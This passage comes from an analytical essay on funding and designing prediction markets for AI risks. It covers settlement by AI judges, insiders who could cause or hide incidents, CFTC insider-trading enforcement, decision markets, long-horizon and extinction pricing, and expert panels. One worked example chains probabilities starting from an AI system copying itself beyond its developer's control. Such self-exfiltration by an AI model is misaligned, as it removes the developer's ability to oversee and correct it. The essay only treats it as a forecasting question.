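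AI systems could settle questions more cheaply. Kota gave three language models the same search results for 1,189 Kalshi questions and compared their answers with Kalshi's rulings. The best single model agreed with Kalshi 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence agreed 83.4% of the time. Answering No to every question would have scored 59%. When the models debated each other, accuracy fell to about 76%, because some switched from correct answers to wrong ones that other models gave confidently.

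The models did much better on the 47% of questions where they were unanimous and highly confident, agreeing with Kalshi on 97.87% of them. Kota suggests settling such questions automatically and sending the rest to people. That is sensible for sports results, but a 2% error rate is larger than many of the AI risks a sponsor would want to estimate. Accuracy was also below 67% on questions about companies, the category closest to many AI questions, and only ten of the questions were about science and technology. Kota used small or older models, so current ones would probably make fewer mistakes, though they might still make the same mistakes as each other. A model made by a company named in the question would also be a poor choice of judge.

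For a handful of AI questions, the most practical arrangement is probably an independent operator, with an AI system to collect evidence and a separate panel to hear appeals before any payout. The sponsor would have to pay the operator and the panel enough to investigate properly, which could easily cost more than the $1,985 it can expect to lose on the market itself.

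## Traders who can cause, prevent or decide the event

Protecting the record doesn't stop a trader from causing or preventing the event itself, which is called outcome manipulation. For example, an engineer at an AI company might buy Yes shares on the billion-dollar question and then switch off a safeguard. With b = $10,000 and an opening price of 5%, he could make up to $29,957, the same as someone who arranges a false Yes ruling. But the damage would be real, and an appeal panel couldn't undo it.

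Suppose instead that a colleague notices the safeguard is faulty and buys Yes shares without touching it. She is trading on inside knowledge, and her purchase moves the price towards the truth. In an order book, she would profit at the expense of whoever sold her the shares, but in an LMSR market she buys from the program. Chakraborty and Das point out in *Trading On A Rigged Game* that a trader's payoff in such a market depends on the trades before his own, not on later ones by people who can't affect the outcome. So anyone who traded before her and holds his shares until settlement loses nothing because of her. The sponsor pays her from the subsidy, which is meant to reward traders for information.

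She does harm traders who think the price has moved too far and later bet against her. She also takes a profit an outside researcher might have earned. If insiders always trade first, outsiders will stop doing the research.

Katten's *Know the Outcome, Don't Trade* describes two Kalshi cases that illustrate the difference between controlling an outcome and knowing it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American prediction markets, publicised both in February 2026. In one, a political candidate traded on a contract whose outcome they could influence. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *CFTC Issues Prediction Markets Enforcement Advisory* (2026) reports that Kalshi took $2,246.36 from the candidate and suspended them for five years, and that the CFTC said the conduct might violate its bans on manipulation and fraud. In the other, a YouTube channel's editor made $5,397.58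 from bets related to the channel. JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance* reports that he had to pay $20,397.58 and was suspended for two years after failing to cooperate with the investigation.

### Two traders who decide the result

Chakraborty and Das model a market scoring rule in which the traders also determine the outcome. Suppose Alice and Bob are safety evaluators who will each approve or reject a new AI model, and a share pays 50 cents for each approval. Each has private evidence about the model. The price opens at 50 cents and Alice trades first. Bob may trade next, but with a known probability he stays out. Then both announce their decisions at the same time. If Bob has stayed out, he decides honestly. Otherwise, each does whatever pays best.

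Once Alice has lowered the price, she earns more from a rejection than from an approval, so everyone can infer that she will reject. Bob can then profit either by rejecting too and moving the price to zero, or by approving and moving it to 50 cents, because he knows there will be exactly one approval. Under the LMSR, he earns the same either way if Alice left the price at 20 cents. He earns more by approving if she left it lower, which costs her money, and more by rejecting if she left it higher.

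So if Alice expects Bob to trade, she moves the price to 20 cents and no further, and Bob rejects the model regardless of his evidence. With b = $10,000, Alice makes $4,700, Bob makes $2,231, and the sponsor loses the full $6,931. If Alice thinks Bob's evidence is probably favourable, she raises the price to 80 cents instead, and they both approve. In either case the final price predicts the decisions perfectly, but it doesn't show whether the model is safe.

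If Bob is likely enough to stay out of the market, Alice has to guess what he will honestly decide. She then sets the price at the average result she expects, and onlookers can work out her evidence from the price if her evidence helps predict his. But she may still vote to suit her bet instead of her evidence.

Chakraborty and Das call this the low-participation case. In their model, under the LMSR, it requires the chance that Bob trades to be at most 20%, and in two worked examples the chance must be below 17% and below 4%. A 25% chance that Bob will trade is always enough for Alice to plan on collusion.

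The model applies most directly to people who settle bets. Chakraborty and Das give the example of Augur, a platform whose "reporters" vote on outcomes and can also bet on them. A sponsor should ban trading by the people who settle its bets and by any small group whose decisions define the event. When many people who don't trade also affect the outcome, two colluding traders have less influence over it, and the price again reflects some private evidence.

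### Employees who push in opposite directions

*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) studies employees who bet on whether their company will finish a project on time. The employees trade with each other, not with an automated market maker. They start from different opinions, dislike risk, and can each raise or lower the log odds of success at a personal cost.

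Optimists buy Yes shares and then help the project, while pessimists buy No shares and then hinder it. Their efforts partly cancel out, so some of the effort is wasted. The rest changes the project's chance of success, so by running the market the company has altered the probability it wanted to measure.

In this model, a market on an event priced below 50% always makes the event more likely overall, which is worrying for a rare risk. If two traders are equally cautious, each one's incentive to interfere is proportional to the gap between his own probability and the price. Suppose the price of an incident is 5%, and one trader believes the probability is 10% while the other believes it is 2.4%, which is equally far from the price in log odds. The first gap is about twice the second, so the trader betting on an incident tries harder to cause one than the other does to prevent it.

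That result assumes that causing the event is as easy as preventing it. At an AI company, fixing a safeguard is someone's job, while breaking one may be a crime, so traders there could easily be more likely to prevent the event than to cause it. Ottaviani and Sørensen left it to others to measure how much outcome manipulation happens in real companies.

### Payments that never reward harm

A sponsor could try to design payments so that nobody gains by making the outcome worse. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, characterise the proper scoring rules that achieve this. They also prove that with n participants, any such mechanism can cost the sponsor on the order of n times as much as an ordinary one in the worst case.

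The extra cost comes from a bonus that the institute pays when no incident happens. Suppose the expert who reported 10% against the institute's estimate of 5% is an engineer who could cause an incident. She gains $6,931 if one happens and loses $541 if none does, so she would prefer an incident. A bonus of $29,444 removes that preference for any report up to 50%, because she then receives at least as much without an incident as with one. The bonus doesn't depend on her report, so she still does best by reporting honestly.

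But every participant who could cause an incident needs a separate bonus. Bonuses for a hundred engineers would cost the institute about $2.9 million in the likely case that nothing goes wrong. An LMSR market normally has the advantage that its cost doesn't grow with the number of traders, but that is no longer true when the institute pays these bonuses.

### An employee with a position

Employers already pay something like this bonus, since an engineer who causes an incident may lose her job. Suppose she earns $300,000 a year, has a 50% chance of being caught, and would lose only one year's pay. Her expected loss is $150,000, five times the most she could make in the market with b = $10,000. Lawsuits and prison would add to that loss. Her maximum profit would exceed $150,000 only if b were above about $50,000, but the market would need a far larger b to resist a rich price manipulator.

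Someone who wants to cause an incident out of anger or conviction would be harder to deter, and the prize would only add to a motive they already have. If the company's stock is publicly traded, they could probably make more by betting against it.

Neglect seems a more realistic danger than sabotage, because an employee who would never break a safeguard to make her shares pay out might still be slower to report a broken one. Once she has traded, her incentive to affect the outcome depends on how many shares she holds, not on the profit she first expected. If she paid $541 to raise the price from 5% to 10%, she owns 7,472 Yes shares and is $7,472 better off if an incident happens than if none does.

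An employee who bets on No, by contrast, gains if the event does not happen. Lowering the price from 5% to 1% takes 16,507 No shares, which pay her $16,507 if the market resolves to No. If she later discovers a dangerous fault, that payout gives her a useful incentive to fix it, but an equal incentive to hide any incident it causes. She may be able to hide one. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concludes that, for now, AI laboratories alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

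The sponsor could limit how many shares each employee may hold. A limit of 1,000 shares caps the incentive at $1,000, but with b = $10,000, an employee with alarming evidence could then raise the price only from 5% to 5.5%. A company could instead allow its staff to buy only No shares. That would remove the reward for causing an incident, but the market would lose the staff's warnings, and they would still have a reason to hide an incident.

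### The OpenAI dismissal and the rules on insiders

In February 2026, OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential company information to trade on prediction markets, including Polymarket. According to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED, OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades, but said its policy bars staff from using non-public information in outside financial markets.

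The analytics firm Unusual Whales found 77 suspicious positions in 60 Polymarket wallets on events related to OpenAI. Thirteen new wallets bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. These patterns suggest that people traded on leaks, but they don't show who the traders were, and no public evidence connects them to the dismissed employee. There is also no sign in this case that someone changed a launch to win a bet.

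In a larger but unproven case, federal authorities charged a Google employee with insider trading after he won more than $1 million on Polymarket. Hively (2026) reported the charge in June in *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets*.

American law doesn't ban all trading on private knowledge in these markets. The CFTC's Rule 180.1 forbids manipulation and fraud, but according to JD Supra it doesn't expressly prohibit insider trading, because private information has always helped these markets find accurate prices. Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* says the offence is misusing confidential information in breach of a duty to its source, and treats influence over an outcome as a warning sign. So an independent researcher who discovers a fault through her own work could probably trade on it, while an employee who learns of the same fault in a confidential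 meeting could not.

Enforcement became stricter during 2026. Lowenstein Sandler's *CFTC and Kalshi Announce Enforcement Actions Targeting Prediction Markets* reports the CFTC's first insider-trading complaint over event contracts, against a soldier who allegedly used classified intelligence to bet on Polymarket. In April, Kalshi also published notices against three political candidates who had bet on their own campaigns.

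In November, the CFTC finalised a rule that requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities. The new reporting system starts on 29 January 2027, though some requirements begin later (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). The proposed version covered each customer's occupation and employer, which the CFTC considered particularly important for detecting insider trading (Seward & Kissel, *CFTC Publishes Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Prediction Markets*). An exchange with that information could flag an employee of an AI company who bets on that company's incidents.

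A separate proposed rule would let the CFTC prohibit exchanges from listing contracts that involve unlawful activity, terrorism or war if it finds them contrary to the public interest (Greenberg Traurig, *CFTC Proposes New Rules for Events Contracts on Prediction Markets*). The rule might cover a question about an AI agent breaking into a government computer. The final version was under White House review in late November (Jarvis, 2026, *CFTC's Prediction Market Plan Under White House Review*).

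### When the price changes the decision

A market can also change an outcome that none of its traders controls, because other people act on the price. Suppose everyone agrees that an AI system has a 30% chance of causing a billion-dollar incident if its developer deploys it, and a 1% chance otherwise. A regulator will block deployment if the market price implies more than a 10% chance of an incident. If the price is 30%, the regulator blocks the system and the real chance falls to 1%. Anyone who later compares the price with the outcome may conclude that the traders were alarmists, although their warning was correct and useful.

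Traders who foresee this won't leave the price at 30%. But if they lower it to 1%, the regulator allows deployment and the real chance becomes 30%. The price could be right only at exactly 10%, and only if the regulator would then allow deployment about 31% of the time. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) analyses a simplified market in which the price affects the event. If every trader is small relative to the market, the price settles close to a value that remains correct after people react to it. That price is an accurate forecast, but it combines the system's danger with the regulator's expected response, and the regulator wanted to know only the danger.

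The solution is to run a separate market for each option, using the conditional bets described earlier. One market estimates the chance of an incident if the developer deploys the system, and another estimates it if the developer doesn't. The operator cancels all bets in the market for the option the developer doesn't choose. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) defines a decision market as a set of such conditional markets together with a rule for choosing an option from their prices.

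### Why traders may mislead the decision-maker

Traders have a reason to lie if the decision maker always chooses the option with the best forecast. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance, but an expert believes the right numbers are 70% and 80%. If she honestly raises A's price to 70%, the manager still hires B, her bet on A is void, and she earns nothing. If she also pushes B's price below 70%, the manager hires A, and she expects to profit from her bet on A. Her false bet on B is void, so it costs her nothing.

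With AI risks, the same incentive could favour the more dangerous option. Suppose a government will either allow a system now or delay it for six months to add safeguards, choosing the option with the lower market price for an incident. The prices are 5% for allowing it now and 2% for delaying. An evaluator finds evidence that the risk of allowing it now is 10%. If she corrects only that price, the government still delays and she earns nothing.

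But if she also raises the price for delaying from 2% to 11%, the government ignores her warning and allows the system now. With b = $10,000, she expects to make $207 on her honest bet, and she gets her money back on the false one because the government didn't delay. Another trader could expect to make about $600 by correcting the false price, so she would do best to place the false bet just before the market closes.

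### Giving every option a chance

Chen and colleagues propose that the decision-maker choose at random, giving the best option a high probability and every other option some chance. The market pays only on the chosen option, and if that option had probability d of being chosen, it multiplies the payments by 1/d. A trader's expected payment on an option is then d × (1/d) times her usual score, so d cancels out and she can't gain by changing which option the decision-maker is likely to choose.

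Suppose the government in the example has a 99% chance of delaying the system and a 1% chance of allowing it now. The evaluator's bet on allowing it now counts only 1% of the time, but it pays 100 times as much, so she still expects to make $207. Changing the other price no longer helps her.

Chen and colleagues prove that if honesty is always the single best choice for each trade in a decision market, the market must give every option some chance of being chosen. If an option has no chance, two experts who disagree only about that option will get the same score from any given report, so no payment rule can make honesty the single best choice for both.

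The sponsor may have to pay more when the chance is smaller. The table covers a hypothetical case in which the market on allowing the system now opens at 5% and closes at 30%, delaying carries a 2% risk, and an incident does exactly $1 billion of damage.

| Chance of allowing the system now | Bets multiplied by | Sponsor's largest loss on that option | Expected damage added by randomising |
|---|---|---|---|
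| 10% | 10 | $300,000 | $28 million |
| 1% | 100 | $3 million | $2.8 million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $30 million | $280,000 |

This may still be worthwhile. If the government would have allowed the system now without the market's warning, delaying 99% of the time avoids $277 million of expected damage. The case is much weaker if the government would probably have delayed anyway, or if the possible harm is so large that nobody should accept even a 0.1% chance of choosing the dangerous option.

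The proof also assumes that traders don't mind risk. With bets multiplied by 100, the evaluator has to stake $54,000 to raise the price from 5% to 10%. By the earlier rule for cautious traders, someone with a risk tolerance of $10,000 would move the price only about 1% of the way to her belief. The sponsor could reduce b to $100 to make the stakes manageable, but then the evaluator would expect to earn about $2.

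The government also has to keep its promise to act on the random draw. Chen and colleagues admit that it isn't credible for a manager to hire a slower developer because of a random draw. It is even harder to believe that a minister would follow the draw and allow an AI system that market prices suggest is dangerous. If traders expect the minister to refuse, they again have a reason to lie.

### Alternatives to a lottery

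If the sponsor trusts one expert, it doesn't need a lottery. According to a comment on *Conditional Prediction with Zero-Sum Training*, a sponsor can pay a single forecaster to reveal the best option and its expected value, but essentially nothing more. For example, an expert who receives a fixed bonus if no incident happens has a reason to recommend the safest option, but not to say how dangerous the other options are. This method also doesn't extend to an open market where many people trade in turn.

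In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson makes forecasters compete for a fixed total, so one gains only what another loses. A forecaster who steers the decision towards an easily predicted option then helps their rival as much as themselves. With a suitable decision rule, the decision-maker can choose the best option with certainty, and honesty about every option is still each forecaster's best strategy. The comment describes an earlier version of this result as applying to two forecasters with the same information. That condition suits two copies of an AI model better than a market meant to combine what different people know.

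None of these methods deals with a developer that profits from deployment itself. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) studies an agent who is paid for an accurate report and also gains if the report leads to approval. It finds that the agent's best report differs from its belief by a predictable amount, so the decision-maker can compensate by setting a stricter standard.

Suppose a developer reports its own risk estimate under the logarithmic rule with b = $10,000, and must report 5% or less to get an approval worth $1,000 to it. It will report 5% even if it believes the risk is 17%. If the regulator lowers the limit to about 0.27%, the developer will meet it only if it believes the risk is 5% or less. But if approval is worth $10 million, the developer would report practically any number the regulator asked for.

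Randomising is easier to defend when every option is tolerable. A government could use it to choose which of two competent laboratories evaluates a model, or which of two safeguards to try first. When the decision is whether to deploy a dangerous system, it would be safer to treat conditional prices as one piece of advice among several, because a trader can gain less by distorting a price that has less influence on the decision.

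But if a regulator relies on other evidence, conditional prices may again fail to show cause and effect. For example, if it approves only systems that pass its confidential tests, the price of an incident given approval will be low, even if approving an untested system would be very dangerous.

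## Using such markets for AI risks, from measured capabilities to catastrophe

Test scores are the easiest AI outcomes to bet on because the sponsor can choose the test, publish the scoring program before trading starts and pay the winners within weeks. But the price only estimates the chance of a particular score, and people still have to judge what that score means for safety.

### Measured capabilities

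Gensyn, a company that builds decentralised computing networks for AI, has run LMSR markets of this kind on its platform Delphi. Gensyn's *Overview of LMSR Market Design for Delphi* (2025) describes bets on which of several AI models will win a competition. Each share pays one token if its model wins. A pool of money called the vault covers the market maker's losses and receives a fee on every trade. Gensyn funded the vault itself during the test phase and planned to let outsiders invest later.

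In the company's example, ten models compete and the vault can lose at most 40,000 tokens, which makes b about 17,400. With a 1% fee, people would have to trade 4 million tokens' worth of shares to guarantee that the fees covered that loss. A specialised question about AI risk would be unlikely to attract trading worth a hundred times its subsidy.

The overview also estimates the cost of moving a price from p to p′ as roughly b·ln(p′/p), but this is the trader's profit if his model wins. Raising one of the ten models from 10% to 50% takes about 10,200 tokens by the earlier formula for a manipulator's stake, not the 28,000 given by the overview's formula. A sponsor who chose b by the overview's rule would get a market much cheaper to manipulate than expected.

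Gensyn plans to settle these competitions with a fixed evaluation program that gives identical results on any computer. If two evaluators disagree, a referee finds the first step where their calculations differ and reruns it. This would expose a dishonest scorer, but it would not help if the test measured the wrong thing or a model cheated on it.

Delphi had changed considerably by its public launch, which Gensyn (2026) announced on 22 April. According to a notice on Gensyn's *Introducing Delphi*, people can now create markets on any topic, although The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* reports that only invited users could at launch. An AI model with fixed weights decides the outcomes. Anyone can rerun it to check that it gives the same answer, but this doesn't show that the answer is correct. Gensyn reports "millions" in test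 volume, but people were trading test tokens, so this is little evidence of how they would bet their own money.

None of these accounts describes a market on an AI incident or catastrophe, and there seems to be no documented live LMSR market on AI risk elsewhere. The launch announcements don't mention the LMSR, so it is unclear whether Delphi still uses it.

AI questions on the larger venues are often too vague to be very useful. Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026), in *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, cite a Polymarket question on which company would have the best AI model at the end of June. They would prefer questions about particular benchmarks, or about thresholds such as the "coffee test", in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. But a benchmark question is useful only briefly, because once most models score near the maximum, its price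 gives no further information about progress.

They also want markets on the employment and wage figures that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes for about 830 occupations. These markets wouldn't isolate the effect of AI, but they would settle on figures that are hard to manipulate. A few million dollars might be enough to distort the sales of one product, but not the number of bookkeepers in the United States.

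Fradkin and colleagues ask AI companies, other technology companies and philanthropists to pay for such markets. The money would mainly reward people for posting offers in order books, so this is not a proposal for the LMSR. Polymarket already lets sponsors fund such rewards. Fradkin and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much money it would take to get good forecasts.

### Recorded incidents

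In a market on AI incidents, the price estimates the chance that an incident happens and is recorded. Its main use is to show how the risk changes as news arrives, which could help people prepare. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* imagines 100 AI questions on Polymarket with $1 million of liquidity each. It also suggests that donors commit money in advance, such as $100 million if an AI-enabled cyberattack does more than $1 billion of damage. They could release the money early, when a trusted forecast reaches 5%, 50% or 75%.

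A trigger like that would make manipulation very profitable. Suppose the sponsor of an LMSR market is willing to lose $1 million and opens the market at 1%, the true risk. The sponsor can set b as high as about $217,000. Someone who hoped to receive part of the $100 million could then raise the price to 5% with a stake of about $9,000 and an average loss of about $5,400. Other traders would have to stake about $349,000 to bring the price back to 1%. A donor could make the trigger safer, but slower, by requiring the price to stay above 5% for several months and a separate group of forecasters to agree.

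Employees of AI companies often hear about near misses before anyone else. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, suggests that AI companies run internal markets and give their staff money that they must use to trade. Staff would not need to risk their own savings, and an LMSR market maker would suit a market with so few traders. But the company would control the market, so outsiders would need some guarantee of seeing the prices.

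### Ten years without interest

Many of the worst risks are ten or more years away, and tying up a stake for that long costs traders money. Suppose everyone agrees that a catastrophe has a 5% chance within ten years, the venue pays no interest on stakes, and traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere. Elsewhere, each dollar would grow to about $1.48 (1.04^10) over the ten years.

A Yes share is worth 5 cents on average when the market settles. A trader who cares only about average winnings buys it at price p only if 0.05/p is more than 1.48, so p has to be below about 3.4%. A No share costs 1 − p and is worth 95 cents on average. He buys it only if 0.95/(1 − p) is more than 1.48, so p has to be above about 35.8%. At any price in between, nobody trades, even though everyone agrees the risk is 5%.

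Pushing the price from 5% to 35% in a market with b = $10,000 costs $3,795. A corrector would have to stake $19,459 to push it back to 5% and would gain $2,632 on average, a return of less than 14% over ten years. The same money would earn 48% elsewhere over that time.

Genuine evidence also moves the price too little, or not at all. If the price is 5% and new evidence shows that the risk is only 1%, nobody buys No. If the evidence shows that the risk is 10%, traders raise the price only to 6.8%.

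The gap is narrower when the wait is shorter or the venue pays interest. The table assumes that everyone believes the risk is 5% and could earn 4% elsewhere. The last two columns also assume that the venue pays interest on the whole stake at 3.25%, the rate Kalshi was offering in early 2026.

| Years to settlement | No interest: people buy Yes below | No interest: people buy No when Yes is above | 3.25% interest: people buy Yes below | 3.25% interest: people buy No when Yes is above |
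|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 8.7% | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 12.2% | 4.9% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 21.9% | 4.8% | 8.4% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 35.8% | 4.7% | 11.6% |

Real markets show a similar bias. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) cites a study by Page and Clemen of 1,787 Intrade markets, which found that distant unlikely events tended to be overpriced and distant likely ones underpriced. With more than 100 days to go, prices of 20% and 80% were off by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points. Some of this error may instead arise because people know less about distant events.

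### An experiment with interest

Few long markets have settled since Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, so Maresca tested the idea in simulated markets with ten AI traders, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. He gave each trader $10,000 and told half to have a high tolerance for risk and half a medium one.

The traders bet on an event whose true probability, unknown to them, was either 5% or 95%. Each saw the results of 200 random draws made with that probability, and then they traded with each other for ten rounds through an order book. They could put their remaining money in a safe investment or a risky one. The event was four days away in half the markets and two years away in the other half. Over two years, the safe investment returned 8% and the risky one an average of 20%. Maresca ran 100 markets of each kind, with and without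 interest.

| Wait | Interest on positions | Average error of the final price | Share of wealth in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | No | 2.0 points | 74.9% |
| 4 days | Yes | 2.0 points | 74.4% |
| 2 years | No | 2.8 points | 16.9% |
| 2 years | Yes | 2.1 points | 61.6% |

The two-year wait added only 0.72 points to the error, while a theoretical model had predicted about 6. Interest removed about 83% of the added error, but it had a larger effect on how much money traders put into the market. Maresca suggests that this extra money could make long markets harder to manipulate, though he didn't test that.

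The small error is less reassuring for an LMSR market, where the price starts where the sponsor sets it and stays there until someone has a reason to move it. Maresca also left out AI traders with a low tolerance for risk because they rarely took part in trial runs. A specialised market on AI risk would have trouble attracting risk-averse people too. Even the best markets in the experiment were off by 2 percentage points, which is a lot when the true risk is 5%.

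The sponsor of an LMSR market could avoid the interest problem by pricing shares in units of a government bond fund. Traders would pay in fund units, each winning share would pay one unit, and the sponsor would hold its reserve in the same fund. Everyone's stake would grow while they waited, and the gap in the table would close for traders whose alternative was a safe bond. People who expected 10% a year from the stock market might still stay away.

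### Why nobody can win a bet on extinction

A Yes share on human extinction pays a dollar only if everyone is dead, so its owner can never collect. A No share pays a dollar in every future where money is useful. If stakes earn a full return, traders should therefore keep buying No until the price of Yes is close to zero, whether the risk of extinction is one in a million or one in two.

If stakes earn nothing for ten years, people buy No only when it costs less than about 68 cents, because a dollar in ten years is worth no more than that today. An LMSR market that opened at 5% would then stay at 5%, because No would cost 95 cents. The price would depend on interest rates and the sponsor's opening guess, not on the danger.

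A pessimist could profit by buying Yes now and selling at a higher price when the danger became obvious, but only if the buyers expected to resell for even more, since they couldn't collect after extinction either. A reader commenting on *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* recalled people betting against extinction and reasoning "free internet points, if I'm wrong I'm dead".

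Catastrophes with survivors cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose a dollar after the catastrophe would be worth m times as much to traders as a dollar without it. If they believe the chance is π, they will move the price to

πm/(πm + 1 − π).

Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 5%. Traders who expect money to be half as useful after the catastrophe move the price to 2.6%. Traders who instead think the venue has only a 20% chance of surviving to pay them move it to about 1%. But people who would need the payout to rebuild their homes might value it three times as much, which would move the price to 13.6%. An onlooker can't tell from the price which of these people are trading. For a question such as whether an AI system will cause more than a million deaths before 2040, the distortion could easily be larger than the disagreement the market is supposed to settle.

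### Precursors and chains of conditions

Sponsors can ask instead about smaller events that would make a catastrophe more likely. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends groups of early warning signs, each closely related to the long-term outcome but not to the other signs. Abaluck's suggested questions for AI include how much a model can speed up the training of other models, whether there are biosecurity failures that stop short of disaster, and whether a model can persuade people to take costly actions.

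These questions settle often enough to test how accurate the forecasters are, but somebody has to estimate separately how much the catastrophe depends on the warning sign.

Markets with several damage thresholds can help estimate the chance of a large incident from the rates of smaller ones. Suppose markets on the number of incidents in a year imply an average of 0.8 that do more than $10 million of damage and 0.2 that do more than $100 million. If the average falls by the same factor of four between $100 million and $1 billion, it is 0.05 for $1 billion, or about a 5% chance of at least one such incident. If it falls by a factor of eight, the chance is about 2.5%, and small incidents can't prove which factor is right for large ones, however many there are.

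Another way is to multiply a chain of conditional probabilities. For example, a market might give a 20% chance that an AI system will copy itself beyond its developer's control by 2030. If it does, there might be a 25% chance of a billion-dollar incident by 2032, and if that happens too, a 4% chance of more than a million deaths by 2040. The chance of all three is then 0.2%. An LMSR market can handle all three questions with the conditional bets described earlier, but a bet on the last one has only a 5% chance of counting. That cuts the expected reward for researching it by a factor of twenty, even though it is the hardest of the three. If each estimate is too low by a factor of two, the final answer is too low by a factor of eight. The chain also leaves out catastrophes that happen in other ways.

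The last question is also hard to word. Abaluck describes a bet on whether an AI-assisted biological incident will kill at least a million people by June 2029 if OpenAI releases a future model without certain safeguards. He also specifies the place and requires access to the model to have been a substantial cause. Fradkin and colleagues advise against questions that depend on what AI caused, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. A panel of investigators might settle a clear case, but traders would also be betting on how the panel would decide an unclear one.

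Some catastrophes might never get a question. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that nobody has yet imagined many of the possible harms from AI. They propose that one group write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate the likelihood and cost of each. American terrorism insurers already do something similar. For one exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses from a bomb that scattered radioactive caesium over Atlanta. A question about any AI incident costing more than $1 billion would cover unimagined causes in principle, but traders can't price them sensibly without some idea of what they might be.

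### Loans repaid after the date

A pessimist can bet on extinction if he gets his money first. Suppose a lender gives him $100 now, and he repays it with interest in ten years if anyone is still alive. The lender could turn $100 into $148 elsewhere, so he asks for at least that much. (He has no reason to charge extra for the risk of extinction, because his other investments would be worthless then too.)

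If the pessimist puts the chance of extinction at 5%, he expects to repay the loan only 95% of the time. He could offer up to $156 and be no worse off on average than if he were certain to repay $148. That raises the interest rate from 4% a year to about 4.5%. The lender would probably worry more about ordinary default. And if a bank would lend to the pessimist at 4%, he has no reason to offer more, whatever he believes about extinction.

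These loans also don't fit an LMSR market, which relies on traders depositing the most they could lose. A pessimist must be able to spend the money before the date, so the loan depends on trust or on collateral that he can use in the meantime.

### Markets that settle on a later forecast

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes an LMSR market that can be settled without observing the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and may each change the probability once. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the last forecast is used to settle the bets of everyone who traded early enough, and the final few forecasters receive a flat fee.

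The cost function is unchanged, but a Yes share now pays r dollars, where r is the last forecaster's probability. Suppose an evaluator raises the price from 5% to 10% with b = $10,000, paying $541 for 7,472 shares. If the last forecast is 12%, each share pays 12 cents and she gains $356. If it is 5%, she loses $167. The market could close within days, which would avoid the ten-year wait and the problem of paying people after extinction.

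The proposal relies on later forecasters having evidence of their own. If enough of them do, one dishonest forecast has little effect on the final forecast, so a forecaster does best by reporting what she believes. Srinivasan and colleagues prove this for rational, risk-neutral traders who start from the same beliefs and whose evidence is independent given the true answer. The proof doesn't cover the earlier case in which an incident requires both a capable model and a careless operator, and one trader knows about the model while another knows about the operator.

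The number of later forecasters that the proof requires depends on how informative their evidence is. Suppose each checks for a sign that appears 70% of the time if a catastrophe is coming and 30% otherwise. The paper's formula then gives six forecasters. But evidence of a rare danger may itself be rare. If the sign appears 10% of the time when a catastrophe is coming and 1% otherwise, the formula gives 466. Fewer might work in practice, because the formula gives a number that is always enough but may be more than the minimum.

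If later forecasters have no evidence and repeat the price, manipulation becomes profitable. In the earlier example, a developer lost $413 on average by pushing the price from 5% to 1%. If the last forecaster repeats the 1%, the developer makes $247 instead. In other equilibria, everyone makes the same report regardless of what they know. Srinivasan and colleagues consider these less plausible because forecasters who don't change the price earn nothing.

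*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls such a market a bubble without fundamental value. It also rejects an apparent success, a market on whether scientific results would replicate. The replications were taking too long, so researchers settled the bets using the final prices. The market predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, but its traders had expected to be paid according to the real results. Srinivasan and colleagues themselves describe experiments as the most important next step.

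They suggest that a sponsor could reserve the last few places for forecasters it trusts. That would make the market harder to corrupt, but the sponsor would then be relying on a panel of experts, which it could consider paying directly.

### Paying a panel instead

A panel avoids several of the problems with distant catastrophes. Its members don't have to tie up their savings, and they get paid whether or not the world survives. The difficulty is giving them a reason to work hard and be honest when nobody can check the answer.

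Karger and colleagues recommend reciprocal scoring. The organiser divides people with good forecasting records into two teams and rewards each team for predicting the other's median forecast. If each team expects the other to study the question carefully, the best way to predict the other's forecast is to do the same. The teams get their scores within days. Karger and colleagues consider this a second-best measure and want organisers to keep testing it on questions that settle, because two teams can agree and both be wrong.

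In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes using a paid survey to set insurance fees. Developers of the largest AI models would have to buy government cover for disasters too large for private insurers, and pay a fee for each training run based on its estimated risk. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risks in the survey. They would be paid using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that gives the highest payments for answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. Respondents who expect most others to answer honestly do best by answering honestly too.

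Developers would still want to underreport risks to lower their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee, making sure independent experts greatly outnumber developers, and fining anyone who colludes. An LMSR market would be a poor alternative source of estimates here because a developer could lower its fee by buying No shares, and the sponsor couldn't exclude those purchases from the price without knowing who had made them.

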